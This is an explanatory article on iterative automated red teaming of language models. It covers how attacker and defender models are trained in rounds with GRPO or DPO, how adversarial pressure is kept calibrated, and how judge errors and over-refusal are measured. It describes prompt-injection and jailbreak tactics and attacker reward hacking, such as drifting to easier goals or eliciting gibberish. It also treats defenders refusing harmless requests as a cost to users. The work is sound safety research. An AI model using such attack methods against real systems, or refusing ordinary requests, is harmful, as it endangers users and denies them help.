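# Keeping adversarial pressure calibrated as target models harden during iterative red teaming

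## Red teaming in rounds against a model that improves

Red teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it misbehave, so that its developer can fix the failures before anyone exploits them. People have long done this by hand, and since 2022 researchers have also trained language models to do it. One model, the attacker, writes inputs, and another, the defender or target, responds to them. In iterative red teaming, the developer then trains the defender on what the attacker found, points the attacker at the new defender, and repeats. Each cycle is a round. If the training works, the defender hardens, meaning that its failure rate under attack falls. Hardening is the goal, but it also removes the failures the attacker was learning from.

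The attacks fall into two main classes, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user prompts a system directly to get around restrictions on its outputs, such as its refusal to help with a crime. A prompt injection is text that overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else, and the person harmed is often the user. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

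Automated red teaming adds a third component, the judge, which is a classifier or language model that determines whether an attack succeeded. The usual summary metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks (or, in some studies, attack goals) for which the judge records a defender failure.

### One round

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system whose rounds contain most of the parts that recent systems share. Each round begins with a seed goal, a harmful behaviour drawn from a public list. The attacker receives the goal and a description of an attack strategy, then writes a prompt, and the defender replies. In the multi-turn version, the attacker reads the reply and writes another prompt, up to a fixed number of turns. The exchange stops early if the judge's score passes 0.9.

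The judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a written rubric, scores each of the defender's replies between 0 and 1. A reply scores above 0 only if it addresses the goal and is either harmful or detailed. Because this score depends only on what the defender wrote, Bullwinkel and colleagues add a second score for the attacker's prompt, covering its coherence, its adherence to the strategy and its faithfulness to the goal.

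Faithfulness matters because an attacker can raise its score by drifting to an easier request. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* by giving the attacker a bonus when a rewritten prompt keeps the harmful or harmless character of its seed and penalizing it otherwise. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) never let an unfaithful attack win a comparison against a faithful one. An attack is valid if it keeps its goal and stays within the limits of a realistic adversary.

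In AdvGRPO, the trainer then freezes the attacker and rewards the defender with one minus the attack score, so full resistance earns 1. With no other reward, the defender could earn full marks by refusing every request. Each training batch therefore also contains harmless requests, which the defender is rewarded for answering relevantly and in detail. Liu and colleagues make over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, harder to avoid. Their attacker also rewrites harmless seeds to look suspicious, and it wins if the defender refuses them.

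### How the attacker learns

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts. The attacker writes several prompts, the judge scores the results, and the training algorithm changes the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The attacker is never given a correct answer, so it learns only from differences in score among the prompts it already produces.

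To know whether a score is good, the algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, drops that network and compares each attempt with others at the same task. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i, meaning the weight and direction of its influence on training, is

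Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that an attacker makes eight attempts at one goal and two succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one of the eight succeeds, that attempt gets about +2.6. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. This dependence on peers is why, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, people often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

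If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. A group is informative only if its rewards differ. Graded scores between 0 and 1 make exact ties rarer, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences, so in a group where every attempt fails almost completely, random variation in the judge's scores can look like a real ranking.

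Preference learning needs only a comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better (w) and one worse (l). Their method, DPO, assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between two hidden rewards, and shows that training can skip the step of estimating those rewards. It minimises

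−log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Each step raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, and the step is larger where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

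In AdvGame, the system of Paulus and colleagues, the attacker writes two prompts for one seed, the defender answers both, and the judge picks the answer that better serves the attacker. The defender trains the same way, on pairs of replies to a single prompt. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are poor at giving accurate absolute scores and better at choosing between two texts. Comparisons also produce a winner between two faithful attacks even when the defender refused both, so the training signal does not vanish as it does in GRPO when every attempt in a group gets the same score. It is unclear how much a model can learn from a preference between two refusals.

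### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Both methods normally limit how far the model moves from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities that one model assigns to texts have moved from those of another. Training with a KL penalty maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of text on which the reward is accurate, and preserves variety where the model would otherwise settle on one high-reward answer.

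The size of the effect follows from the solution to this problem, which has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The ideal trained model's probability for each text is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 1, training makes a successful attack about 2.7 times more likely, relative to a failed one, than it was at the start. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A small β can therefore concentrate nearly all of the attacker's output on whatever works at the moment. Raising β keeps the output closer to the reference model's, even if those attacks no longer succeed.

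An early experiment shows how much the strength of the KL penalty matters. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained an attacker to draw offensive replies from a chatbot, using a classifier's judgment of each reply as the reward. Before training, the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. With the weakest of the three penalties they tried, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

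### From a fixed target to a moving one

The chatbot in that experiment never changed, which let the researchers compare settings. As a next step, Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacker and target together, by analogy with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates fake data and another learns to detect it.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built the multi-round version, *MART*, at Meta. They argued that a target's weaknesses shift as it improves, so the attacker must adapt to each new version. They used only fine-tuning on selected examples, not GRPO or DPO. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts resembling its earlier successes, and two reward models scored the target's replies for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the attacker on prompts whose replies fell below a safety threshold, and the target on replies that cleared both a safety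 and a helpfulness threshold. They stopped after four rounds, when only about a tenth of the attacks still worked and new training data had become scarce. *SEAS* (2024) likewise updated an attacking and a target model over three iterations.

Since 2025 several groups have moved to joint online training, in which attacker and defender both learn from new exchanges. Liu and colleagues, whose system Self-RedTeam first circulated in 2025, object that in the older loop the attacker overfits to a frozen defender's flaws while the defender is always patching past attacks. They use self-play instead, with a single model in both roles. Paulus and colleagues keep two separate models because they expect shared weights to entangle the two objectives, and because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues also keep two models, and switch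 which one they update after a fixed number of steps. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learns against a collection of defenders at once.

Training the attacker and defender together (co-training) lets the attacker respond sooner when the defender changes, but it does not guarantee that the two will be evenly matched. Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker alone before co-training because they found that the defender could otherwise dominate.

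### The calibration problem

The attacker's task changes as the defender improves. A prompt that scored 0.9 in the first round may score zero in the third, even with the same goal and rubric. Yet the settings that govern the attacker's learning usually stay fixed from the start, though settings that suited the first defender may not suit the fourth. These include the KL coefficient β, the reward weights, the score that counts as success, the number of attempts per goal, the pool of seed goals, and the number of steps before the two sides swap.

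Together, these settings determine adversarial pressure, which is how often the attacker makes the current defender fail, and with how varied a set of valid attacks. Pressure is too weak when almost every attempt fails. Most of the attacker's groups then contain only equal rewards, and in a GRPO-type loss only the KL term still acts on them, pulling the attacker back towards the model it started as. The defender also stops improving, because it resists almost every attempt and its own rewards barely vary. This state is easy to mistake for success, since a low ASR can mean either that the defender is robust or that the attacker is no longer effective.

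Pressure that is too strong also blocks learning. If every attack succeeds, the attacker has no failures to compare with its successes, and the defender generates no safe replies for training to reinforce. Ge and colleagues had a mild version of this problem in their first round, when few of the target's replies cleared the thresholds. Rather than lower the thresholds and admit worse data, they put a cautionary instruction before the prompts to get safer replies. They dropped the instruction in later rounds because it no longer brought much improvement and tended to make a better target over-cautious. For the last round they sampled several replies per prompt instead of one, because usable new data had run short. They made these changes by hand because the same fixed procedure did not suit both the early and late rounds.

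Adversarial pressure can also produce a high ASR without teaching the defender much. Paulus and colleagues describe how this can happen when the attacker's reward is simply the reverse of the defender's. The attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of deflecting a harmful request, without exposing any unsafe behaviour. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender fragile. Their remedy is to reward the attacker specifically when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The DeepMind attacker that relied on a single word, by contrast, had real successes, but a defender could have countered most of them by learning about one kind of question.

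These problems also need different remedies. An attacker that finds nothing may need easier goals, more attempts or a looser KL penalty, and one that overwhelms the defender may need the opposite. Neither change would help with an attacker that wins by producing gibberish. Someone who tracked only the attack success rate would see a high figure and weaken the attacker instead of fixing the reward.

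## Why settings tuned on a weak target fail on a stronger one

A training method can succeed almost every time against one model and never against another. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a prompt-injection attacker with a form of GRPO adapted to targets that block most attempts. On one benchmark, 95% of its single attempts succeeded against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, later ran the same method directly against two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, the trained attacker made ten attempts at each of 560 test cases and never succeeded. The benchmarks differ, but the main reason for the gap is that the attacker had no successes to learn from when it trained against the newer models.

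### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and earns a binary reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. All G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and all succeed with probability p^G. In every other case the group is informative, so

P(informative) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for questions with checkable answers. The formula's value peaks at p = 0.5 and is symmetrical around that point, so a target that resists 95% of attacks yields as few informative groups as one that resists only 5%.

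| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G needed for 90% informative groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 230 |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1,150 |

The attacker loses most of its informative groups only once the success rate is already low. With 16 attempts per goal, hardening that cuts the success rate from 50% to 5% removes less than half of them, but a further fall to 1% removes almost three-quarters of the rest. At very low success rates, the probability that a group is informative is roughly Gp, so it falls in proportion to p. The attacker then needs about 1/p attempts for each informative group, however it divides them among goals. That is about 500 attempts at p = 0.002, compared with 16 at p = 0.5 with groups of 16.

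GRPO also gives each success more weight as successes become rarer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives an advantage of √(n₋/n₊) for each success in a group with n₊ successes and n₋ failures. A lone success among 16 attempts gets about 3.9, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group, so one lucky phrasing or one mistake by the judge can dominate an update. Yin, Geng and colleagues saw this effect when they ran standard GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker overfitted to the few prompts that had worked, its output lost variety, and its average reward stayed near zero.

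### Goals of mixed difficulty

The formula holds for a single goal, but a training batch mixes easy and hard goals, and putting their average success rate into the formula overstates the number of informative groups. If half the goals always succeed and half never do, the average is 0.5 and the formula predicts that nearly every group will be informative, when in fact none will be. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result with Jensen's inequality. Because the formula's curve bends downwards everywhere, its average over goals can never exceed its value at the average success rate.

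Uninformative groups can be much more common than the average success rate predicts. Nie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using groups of four attempts per problem. In one run, 69% of 800 logged groups were uninformative, compared with the 32% predicted from an average success rate of about 25%. For groups of two, they report 90% against a predicted 56%, with 57.5% of problems never solved and 22.5% always solved. Those shares look like estimates from only two attempts per problem, which would make some hard problems seem impossible, so the count from the training run is more reliable. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports a similar gap in red-teaming logs, with a signal in 39% of groups of 16 at a success rate near 4%, where the formula predicts 50%.

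Training can widen the spread of success rates across prompts. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) describes how easy prompts drift towards success on every attempt while hard ones stay at zero. An attacker's average success rate can therefore hold steady while the groups of attempts with mixed results, which provide its training signal, disappear.

Successes concentrated on a few tasks have an advantage, though, because groups of attempts at those tasks are more likely to be informative. Before training against GPT-5.6-Terra, Yin, Jin and colleagues tested an attacker that they had already trained on two easier models. It made ten attempts at each of 180 tasks, and 1.9% of the attempts succeeded. If every task had been equally hard, it would have broken about 17% of them at least once. It broke 6.1%, so roughly 34 successes fell on 11 tasks. About three in ten attempts at those tasks worked,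 and at that rate a group of ten is almost certain to be informative. After training from this starting point, the attacker broke 45% of the AgentDyn test cases within ten attempts.

An attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano had no successes in the same 1,800 attempts, and further training against GPT-5.6-Terra raised its success rate to only 1.6%. The initial rate may not have been exactly zero, since an average rate of 0.17% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. But at that rate, fewer than 2% of groups of ten would be informative.

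### Fixed weights and the choice of strategy

Many attackers' rewards depend on more than success. Suppose the reward is w × success + novelty, where w is a weight and novelty measures how much an attack differs from earlier ones. The attacker can choose strategy A, which often works but is familiar, or strategy B, which is novel but seldom works. Now suppose hardening cuts both success rates tenfold and leaves novelty unchanged.

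| | Success | Novelty | Reward at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original target | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| B, original target | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| A, hardened target | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| B, hardened target | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.61 |

The attacker does best with strategy A against the original target but with strategy B against the hardened one, even though B then fails 99 times in 100. A scores higher only if the success weight w exceeds the gap in novelty divided by the gap in success, which was 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 before hardening and is 0.4/0.05 = 8 afterwards. The switch to B also leaves less signal for later training. With groups of 16 attempts, A would still produce both successes and failures in 63% of groups, compared with 15% for B. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this kind, in which the success rate of an attacker with a fixed success weight fell sharply against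 Llama chat models.

GRPO adds a second effect because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when uncorrelated rewards are summed, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. A binary success reward has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.49 on the easy target (p = 0.6) and 0.10 on the hard one (p = 0.01). If novelty has a standard deviation of 0.2 and w = 1, the advantage correlates at 0.93 with success and 0.38 with novelty on the easy target. On the hard target, the correlations are about 0.45 and 0.90, so novelty dominates the update even though the reward weights haven't changed.

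When every attack in a group fails, only the novelty reward varies, and the division scales up even small differences in it. Anyone who checks only whether total rewards vary will mistake such a group for an informative one.

Ichihara and colleagues observed the same imbalance in machine translation. They rewarded models for accurate and readable Japanese, and the readability reward varied more. Standard GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy, and one model answered in English, which scored as highly readable. Their remedy was to normalise each reward separately before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar method, which AdvGRPO uses. Separate normalisation stops one reward from dominating another just because it varies more, but it cannot provide a success signal when a group contains no successes.

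### Settings that are too strong for a weak target

Raising w to 8 at the start, in anticipation of a harder target, creates a different problem. Suppose a strategy C has success 0.55 and novelty 0.55 against the original target, so it succeeds nearly as often as A and finds much more varied attacks. At w = 1, C scores 1.10 and A scores 0.80. At w = 8, A scores 5.00 and C scores 4.95, so the attacker settles on A's familiar attacks to gain five more successes per hundred attempts.

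Zhao and colleagues measured this trade-off on a small GPT-2-based chatbot, using an existing attacker rewarded for both success and novelty. When they raised the weight on success from 0.4 to 1, the share of successful attacks rose from 69% to 87%, while a score for varied wording fell from 0.80 to 0.57.

Large groups waste compute in a similar way. A group of 230 makes sense at a success rate of 1%. At 50%, five attempts give a 94% chance of an informative group, and the other 225 could have gone to 45 more goals. The extra attempts make the estimated advantages more precise, but the attacker sees far fewer kinds of failure for the same compute. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) criticises fixed group sizes for spending compute on uninformative problems. Across its training checkpoints, the share of problems on which every attempt failed had a correlation of −0.86 with performance. This correlation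 is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that performs badly will also fail more problems outright.

### The defender's side

The same arithmetic applies to a defender trained with GRPO, with p as the chance that it fails. If it fails against 1% of attacks, about 85% of its groups of 16 contain only safe replies. AdvGRPO trains its attacker first partly to avoid this. Methods that learn from pairs of replies can also run short of data. Tava trains the defender by pairing a refusal with each harmful answer that an attack obtained, and skips the update if a round produces fewer than four pairs.

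The defender may still have plenty to fix at that point. A failure rate of 0.2% means 2,000 failures in a million attacks, yet only 3% of groups of 16 would contain one. The harmless requests in each batch still produce differences in reward, so in principle most of the remaining pressure could favour answering requests, even though the batch contains as many attacks as before. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report such a reversal, and their defenders became safer while staying helpful.

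### Graded rewards

If the judge gives partial credit, attempts can differ in reward even when none succeeds. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) gives an example from outside red teaming. A question-answering model at first earned a task reward only for exactly correct answers, and that reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. After a switch to partial credit for overlapping words, the average task reward was 0.23 by step 5, and rewards varied enough for the model to learn from them.

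*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) uses graded rewards to test the safeguards on a bank's language models. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance with the bank's policy, and the attacker's reward is one minus that score. Only a score below 0.25 counts as a successful attack, but the attacker still gets a higher reward for a reply that partly engages with a forbidden request than for a flat refusal. The attacker can also receive partial credit for getting past a filter that screens requests before they reach the model.

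They also limit the effect of noise in the judge's scores by adding 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing by it. When a group's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01, this shrinks a typical advantage from about 1 to about 0.09. The judge can still make larger errors. On some replies, it credited the attacker with a policy violation that had not occurred.

The benefit should be greatest where successes are rare, and one experiment supports this. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) ask a second model whether each new attack looks more likely to succeed than the best one so far, and add its estimated probability to the reward. Removing this score cut the success rate from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano, and from 36.6% to 25.0% against the more resistant GPT-5-nano. The score requires an extra model call for every attempt and another weight to set. Chen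 and colleagues adjust that weight during training so that the comparison does not outweigh real successes once they appear. Because the score is only a prediction, an attacker could also learn to write attacks that the second model rates highly but that fail against the target.

Partial credit can also change the attacker's goal. Suppose one strategy always gets a vague reply that scores 0.3 and never succeeds, while another succeeds fully one time in ten and otherwise scores 0. A graded reward favours the first strategy, which averages 0.3 against 0.1 for the second. A binary reward favours the second, provided the attacker makes enough attempts to see it succeed.

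### What the other remedies cost

Making more attempts is the simplest remedy. When Nie and colleagues doubled their groups from four to eight answers per problem, accuracy on unseen mathematics problems rose from 28% to 82%. That worked because the model could already solve many of the problems some of the time. But at a success rate of 0.2%, doubling a group of 16 raises the share of informative groups only from 3% to 6%, and each attempt against a commercial model costs money.

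Nie and colleagues also tried replacing the group average with a fixed baseline, so that every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. Even a group of failures then changes the model, by making those attempts less likely. With groups of four, accuracy reached 74% without any extra attempts. A fixed baseline would do little for an attacker that almost never succeeds. Making failures less likely helps only to the extent that it makes successes more likely, and otherwise adds noise. On average, that benefit shrinks as the success rate falls.

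An attacker succeeds sooner against an easier target, but it may learn tactics that fail against stronger ones. Yin, Jin and colleagues trained one attacker on GPT-4o-mini before moving it to GPT-5.6-Luna, where it broke 1.4% of test cases within ten attempts. An attacker that started on GPT-5-nano instead broke 87.5%. In the example they examined, the first attacker had learned to openly override the user's request, a tactic that works on a weak model but that stronger models learn to reject, while the second had learned to present its own task as part of the user's. Each intermediate target also needs its own training run, and the team could not afford one against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise found that training against a relatively strong defender produced attacks that worked better on other models.

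Changing the weights takes little compute, but someone has to decide when to change them and by how much. *PISmith* automates part of that decision. As the average reward falls, it gives more weight to successful attacks and a larger bonus for varied output, and it reduces both as the reward recovers. Neither change helps when every attempt fails, because there are no successes to weight. Adding a new reward is risky because it can destabilize training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward produced better attackers in some runs but caused other runs to collapse.

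Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a model may still pursue the easier of two rewards even when their weights differ greatly. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one is met. In the two-strategy example, this would mean rewarding novelty only in successful attacks. At w = 1, A would receive 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 and B 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 against the original target. If hardening cut both success rates tenfold, both rewards would also fall tenfold, and A would stay ahead without a change to w. But novelty would no longer be rewarded in a group where every attack fails, so the attacker would again learn nothing from that group.

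## Measuring adversarial pressure across rounds

A falling success rate can mean that the defender is getting better or the attacker is getting worse, and a steady rate can mean that both sides are improving or that neither is. Researchers who evolve competing robots faced this problem well before language models. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated predators alongside the prey they had to catch. Over 150,000 generations, the predators' scores against prey of their own generation gradually fell to about 0.25. Yet the final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, and for much of the experiment later predators did better than earlier ones against the final prey. Both sides had improved, but the prey had improved more.

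The same ambiguity appears over shorter periods in red teaming. In self-play runs at OpenAI, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to block its current strategy, and then the attacker moved on to another. A single measurement during a dip would make the defender look lastingly robust.

### Frozen references

The simplest way to tell whether the attacker or the defender has changed is to hold one of them fixed. Suppose success against the current defender falls from 40% to 20%, and the developer has kept copies of the first attacker and the first defender. If the first attacker's success rate also halves against the current defender, while the current attacker still does as well against the first defender, then the defender has hardened. If the first attacker succeeds as often against the current defender as it did against the first, but the current attacker does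 worse against the first defender, then the attacker has weakened.

Tava scored each new attacker against the untrained defender. The share of test goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0.04 or less to 0.73, 0.58 and 0.81 in three runs. That defender never changed, so the attacker must have improved. Success against the defender in training also rose, from about 4% to 40%, so the attacker was learning faster than the defender was hardening. These figures don't show how much the defender hardened, which would require running the untrained attacker against the later defenders.

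A frozen reference stops being useful once one side always wins. The developer then needs a newer reference but should keep the old one for continuity. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes another option from research on poker programs, which is to include hand-written opponents whose strategies never change.

Results also depend on whether the developer freezes an attacker or just a set of attacks. Replaying old attacks takes few resources, but those attacks can't adapt to the defender's actions. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models as agents without any added protection. Fixed injections succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases, whereas an attacker that adapted during the exchange reached 66% and 74%. The adaptive attacker also had other advantages, including five attempts per scenario and the power to rewrite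 the user's message, so adaptation explains only part of that gap.

### What to log each round

| Quantity | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Current attacker's success against the current defender | How many failures the defender has to learn from now |
| Current attacker's success against a frozen defender | Whether the attacker is improving |
| Frozen attacker's success against the current defender | Whether the defender resists attacks it should already know |
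| Share of informative groups, on each side | How much of the batch can teach a group-relative method anything |
| Share of valid attacks | Whether the attacker keeps to its goal and to realistic limits |
| Variety among valid attacks | Whether the defender sees many kinds of failure or one kind repeatedly |
| Over-refusal, and quality of help on harmless tasks | What the hardening costs ordinary users |
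| Agreement with a second judge | Whether the recorded successes are likely to be real |

The share of informative groups should be measured directly, because goals of mixed difficulty pull it below the formula's prediction. Late in Tava's runs, when the success rate was 40%, the formula predicted almost 100% for groups of 16, but the logged share was 89%. The gap can be larger for the defender. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a defender on about 800 plainly harmful requests, which it nearly always refused, and about 800 disguised versions, which it nearly always answered. Its average failure rate was near the ideal 50%, but few groups contained both outcomes. Training still raised the refusal rate on disguised requests from 0% to 48%, and the researchers then switched to supervised examples to raise it further.

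Which attacks count as valid depends on what the check covers. Tava's filter rejects attacks that are too short, too long, or open with a refusal. This catches an attacker that has broken down, but not one that has drifted to an easier goal. OpenAI combines programmatic checks with language-model checks on whether the attack respects the limits set for it, and gives invalid attacks no reward. If the log records only attacks that passed, a rise in the share of rejected attacks will go unnoticed. Tava measures variety by how much of the untrained attacker's spread of attacks remains after training.

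The over-refusal figure depends heavily on which harmless requests the developer chooses. Markasserithodi and colleagues' defender refused none of 100 ordinary instructions but complied with only 44% of 250 XSTest prompts, which are safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. It complied with 96% of questions about public figures' privacy and 8% of requests set in games or stories, framings that jailbreaks often use too. The defender's score on a general test of conversation also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, which a count of refusals would not show.

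### Errors by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error, and both affect the measured rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly records as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

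In their example, two models have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs become less reliable on other models and defences. Successive defenders are different models, so a judge can also become less reliable between rounds. Even a judge whose error rates never change becomes less informative as the defender hardens. With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a true attack success rate of 20% is measured as 22%, and a true rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%. The true rate has fallen twentyfold but the measured rate has fallen less than fourfold, and about 85% of the remaining measured successes are false positives.

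A second judge can expose the first judge's errors if it works differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of 50 selected replies from one of the three targets, the model had only translated the request back into English.

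Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so people also need to label some replies, though they disagree too. Markasserithodi and colleagues had three co-authors rate 100 replies for how fully they met the request. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.47 to 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the raters' average. This is reassuring for the sampled replies, but they did not come from the hardened defender.

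### Success per attempt and success within k attempts

Studies that count goals usually treat a goal as broken if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of that is

P(success within k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When hardening cuts the attack success rate per attempt from 50% to 20%, the success rate within ten attempts only falls from 99.9% to 89%. A later cut from 5% to 1% per attempt lowers the ten-attempt rate from 40% to 10%. Success per attempt is therefore more useful while attacks often work, and success within k attempts becomes useful once they rarely do. In Tava, for example, two of the three untrained attackers never succeeded on the first attempt against the untrained defender, although they broke 23% and 19% of goals within eight attempts. By the end, all three runs had reached 100% within eight attempts, and only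 the first-attempt rate still distinguished them.

The two measures can also move separately. An attacker that succeeds 10% of the time on every goal will break 65% of goals within ten attempts. One that succeeds half the time on a fifth of the goals, and never on the rest, has the same 10% average but breaks only 20% of all goals. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they sampled replies from Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings. The single-reply success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (settings that make output more random). Success within 49 replies rose with temperature, because more prompts moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

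Comparisons across rounds require the same k in every round. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one attack had 392 replies per goal and the other had one. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing their budgets. The first attack scored 64% and the second 32% when the first could use up to 25 replies and the second only one. When each could use up to five, the first scored 16% and the second 66%, although the change also reduced the number of separate searches.

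More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If the defender never fails but the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time, it will mark 63% of goals as broken within 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. The refusal-phrase judge counted success on every request, the stricter judge on half, and an informal manual check on about 42%. The model had refused all 50 in a single-attempt test, so some of the successes gained through repeated attempts appear to be real.

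The formula doesn't apply when the attacker learns between attempts. Man and colleagues allow five attempts and show the attacker a summary of the earlier ones. OpenAI found that an attacker that could see the results of its queries succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. A log should therefore record how many attempts the attacker had and what it could see.

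### The cross-play table

A cross-play table shows each saved attacker's success rate per attempt against each saved defender. In the constructed examples below, A1 is the attacker at the end of round 1 and D1 is the defender it trained against. The developer then trains D2 on A1's attacks, A2 trains against D2, and so on.

Steady progress:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
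| A2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Relapse:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| A2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A developer who tests each attacker only on its current opponent sees only the diagonal, which is 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 in both tables. From these values, the defender appears to be slowly hardening.

Under steady progress, success rises down every column, so each attacker is better than the last against every defender. Success also falls along every row, so every attacker finds each defender harder to break than the last. The defender's average failure rate across the three attackers drops from 0.73 to 0.50 to 0.32. The diagonal understates this improvement because the attacker improves too.

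In the relapse table, D3 resists A2, whose attacks it has just trained on, but A1 breaks D3 65% of the time, slightly more often than A1 broke the original defender. The average failure rate barely changes, going from 0.48 to 0.45 and staying there. The attacker has also lost, or never recovered, a tactic that would work, since A3 trained directly against D3 and still does worse against it than A1 does.

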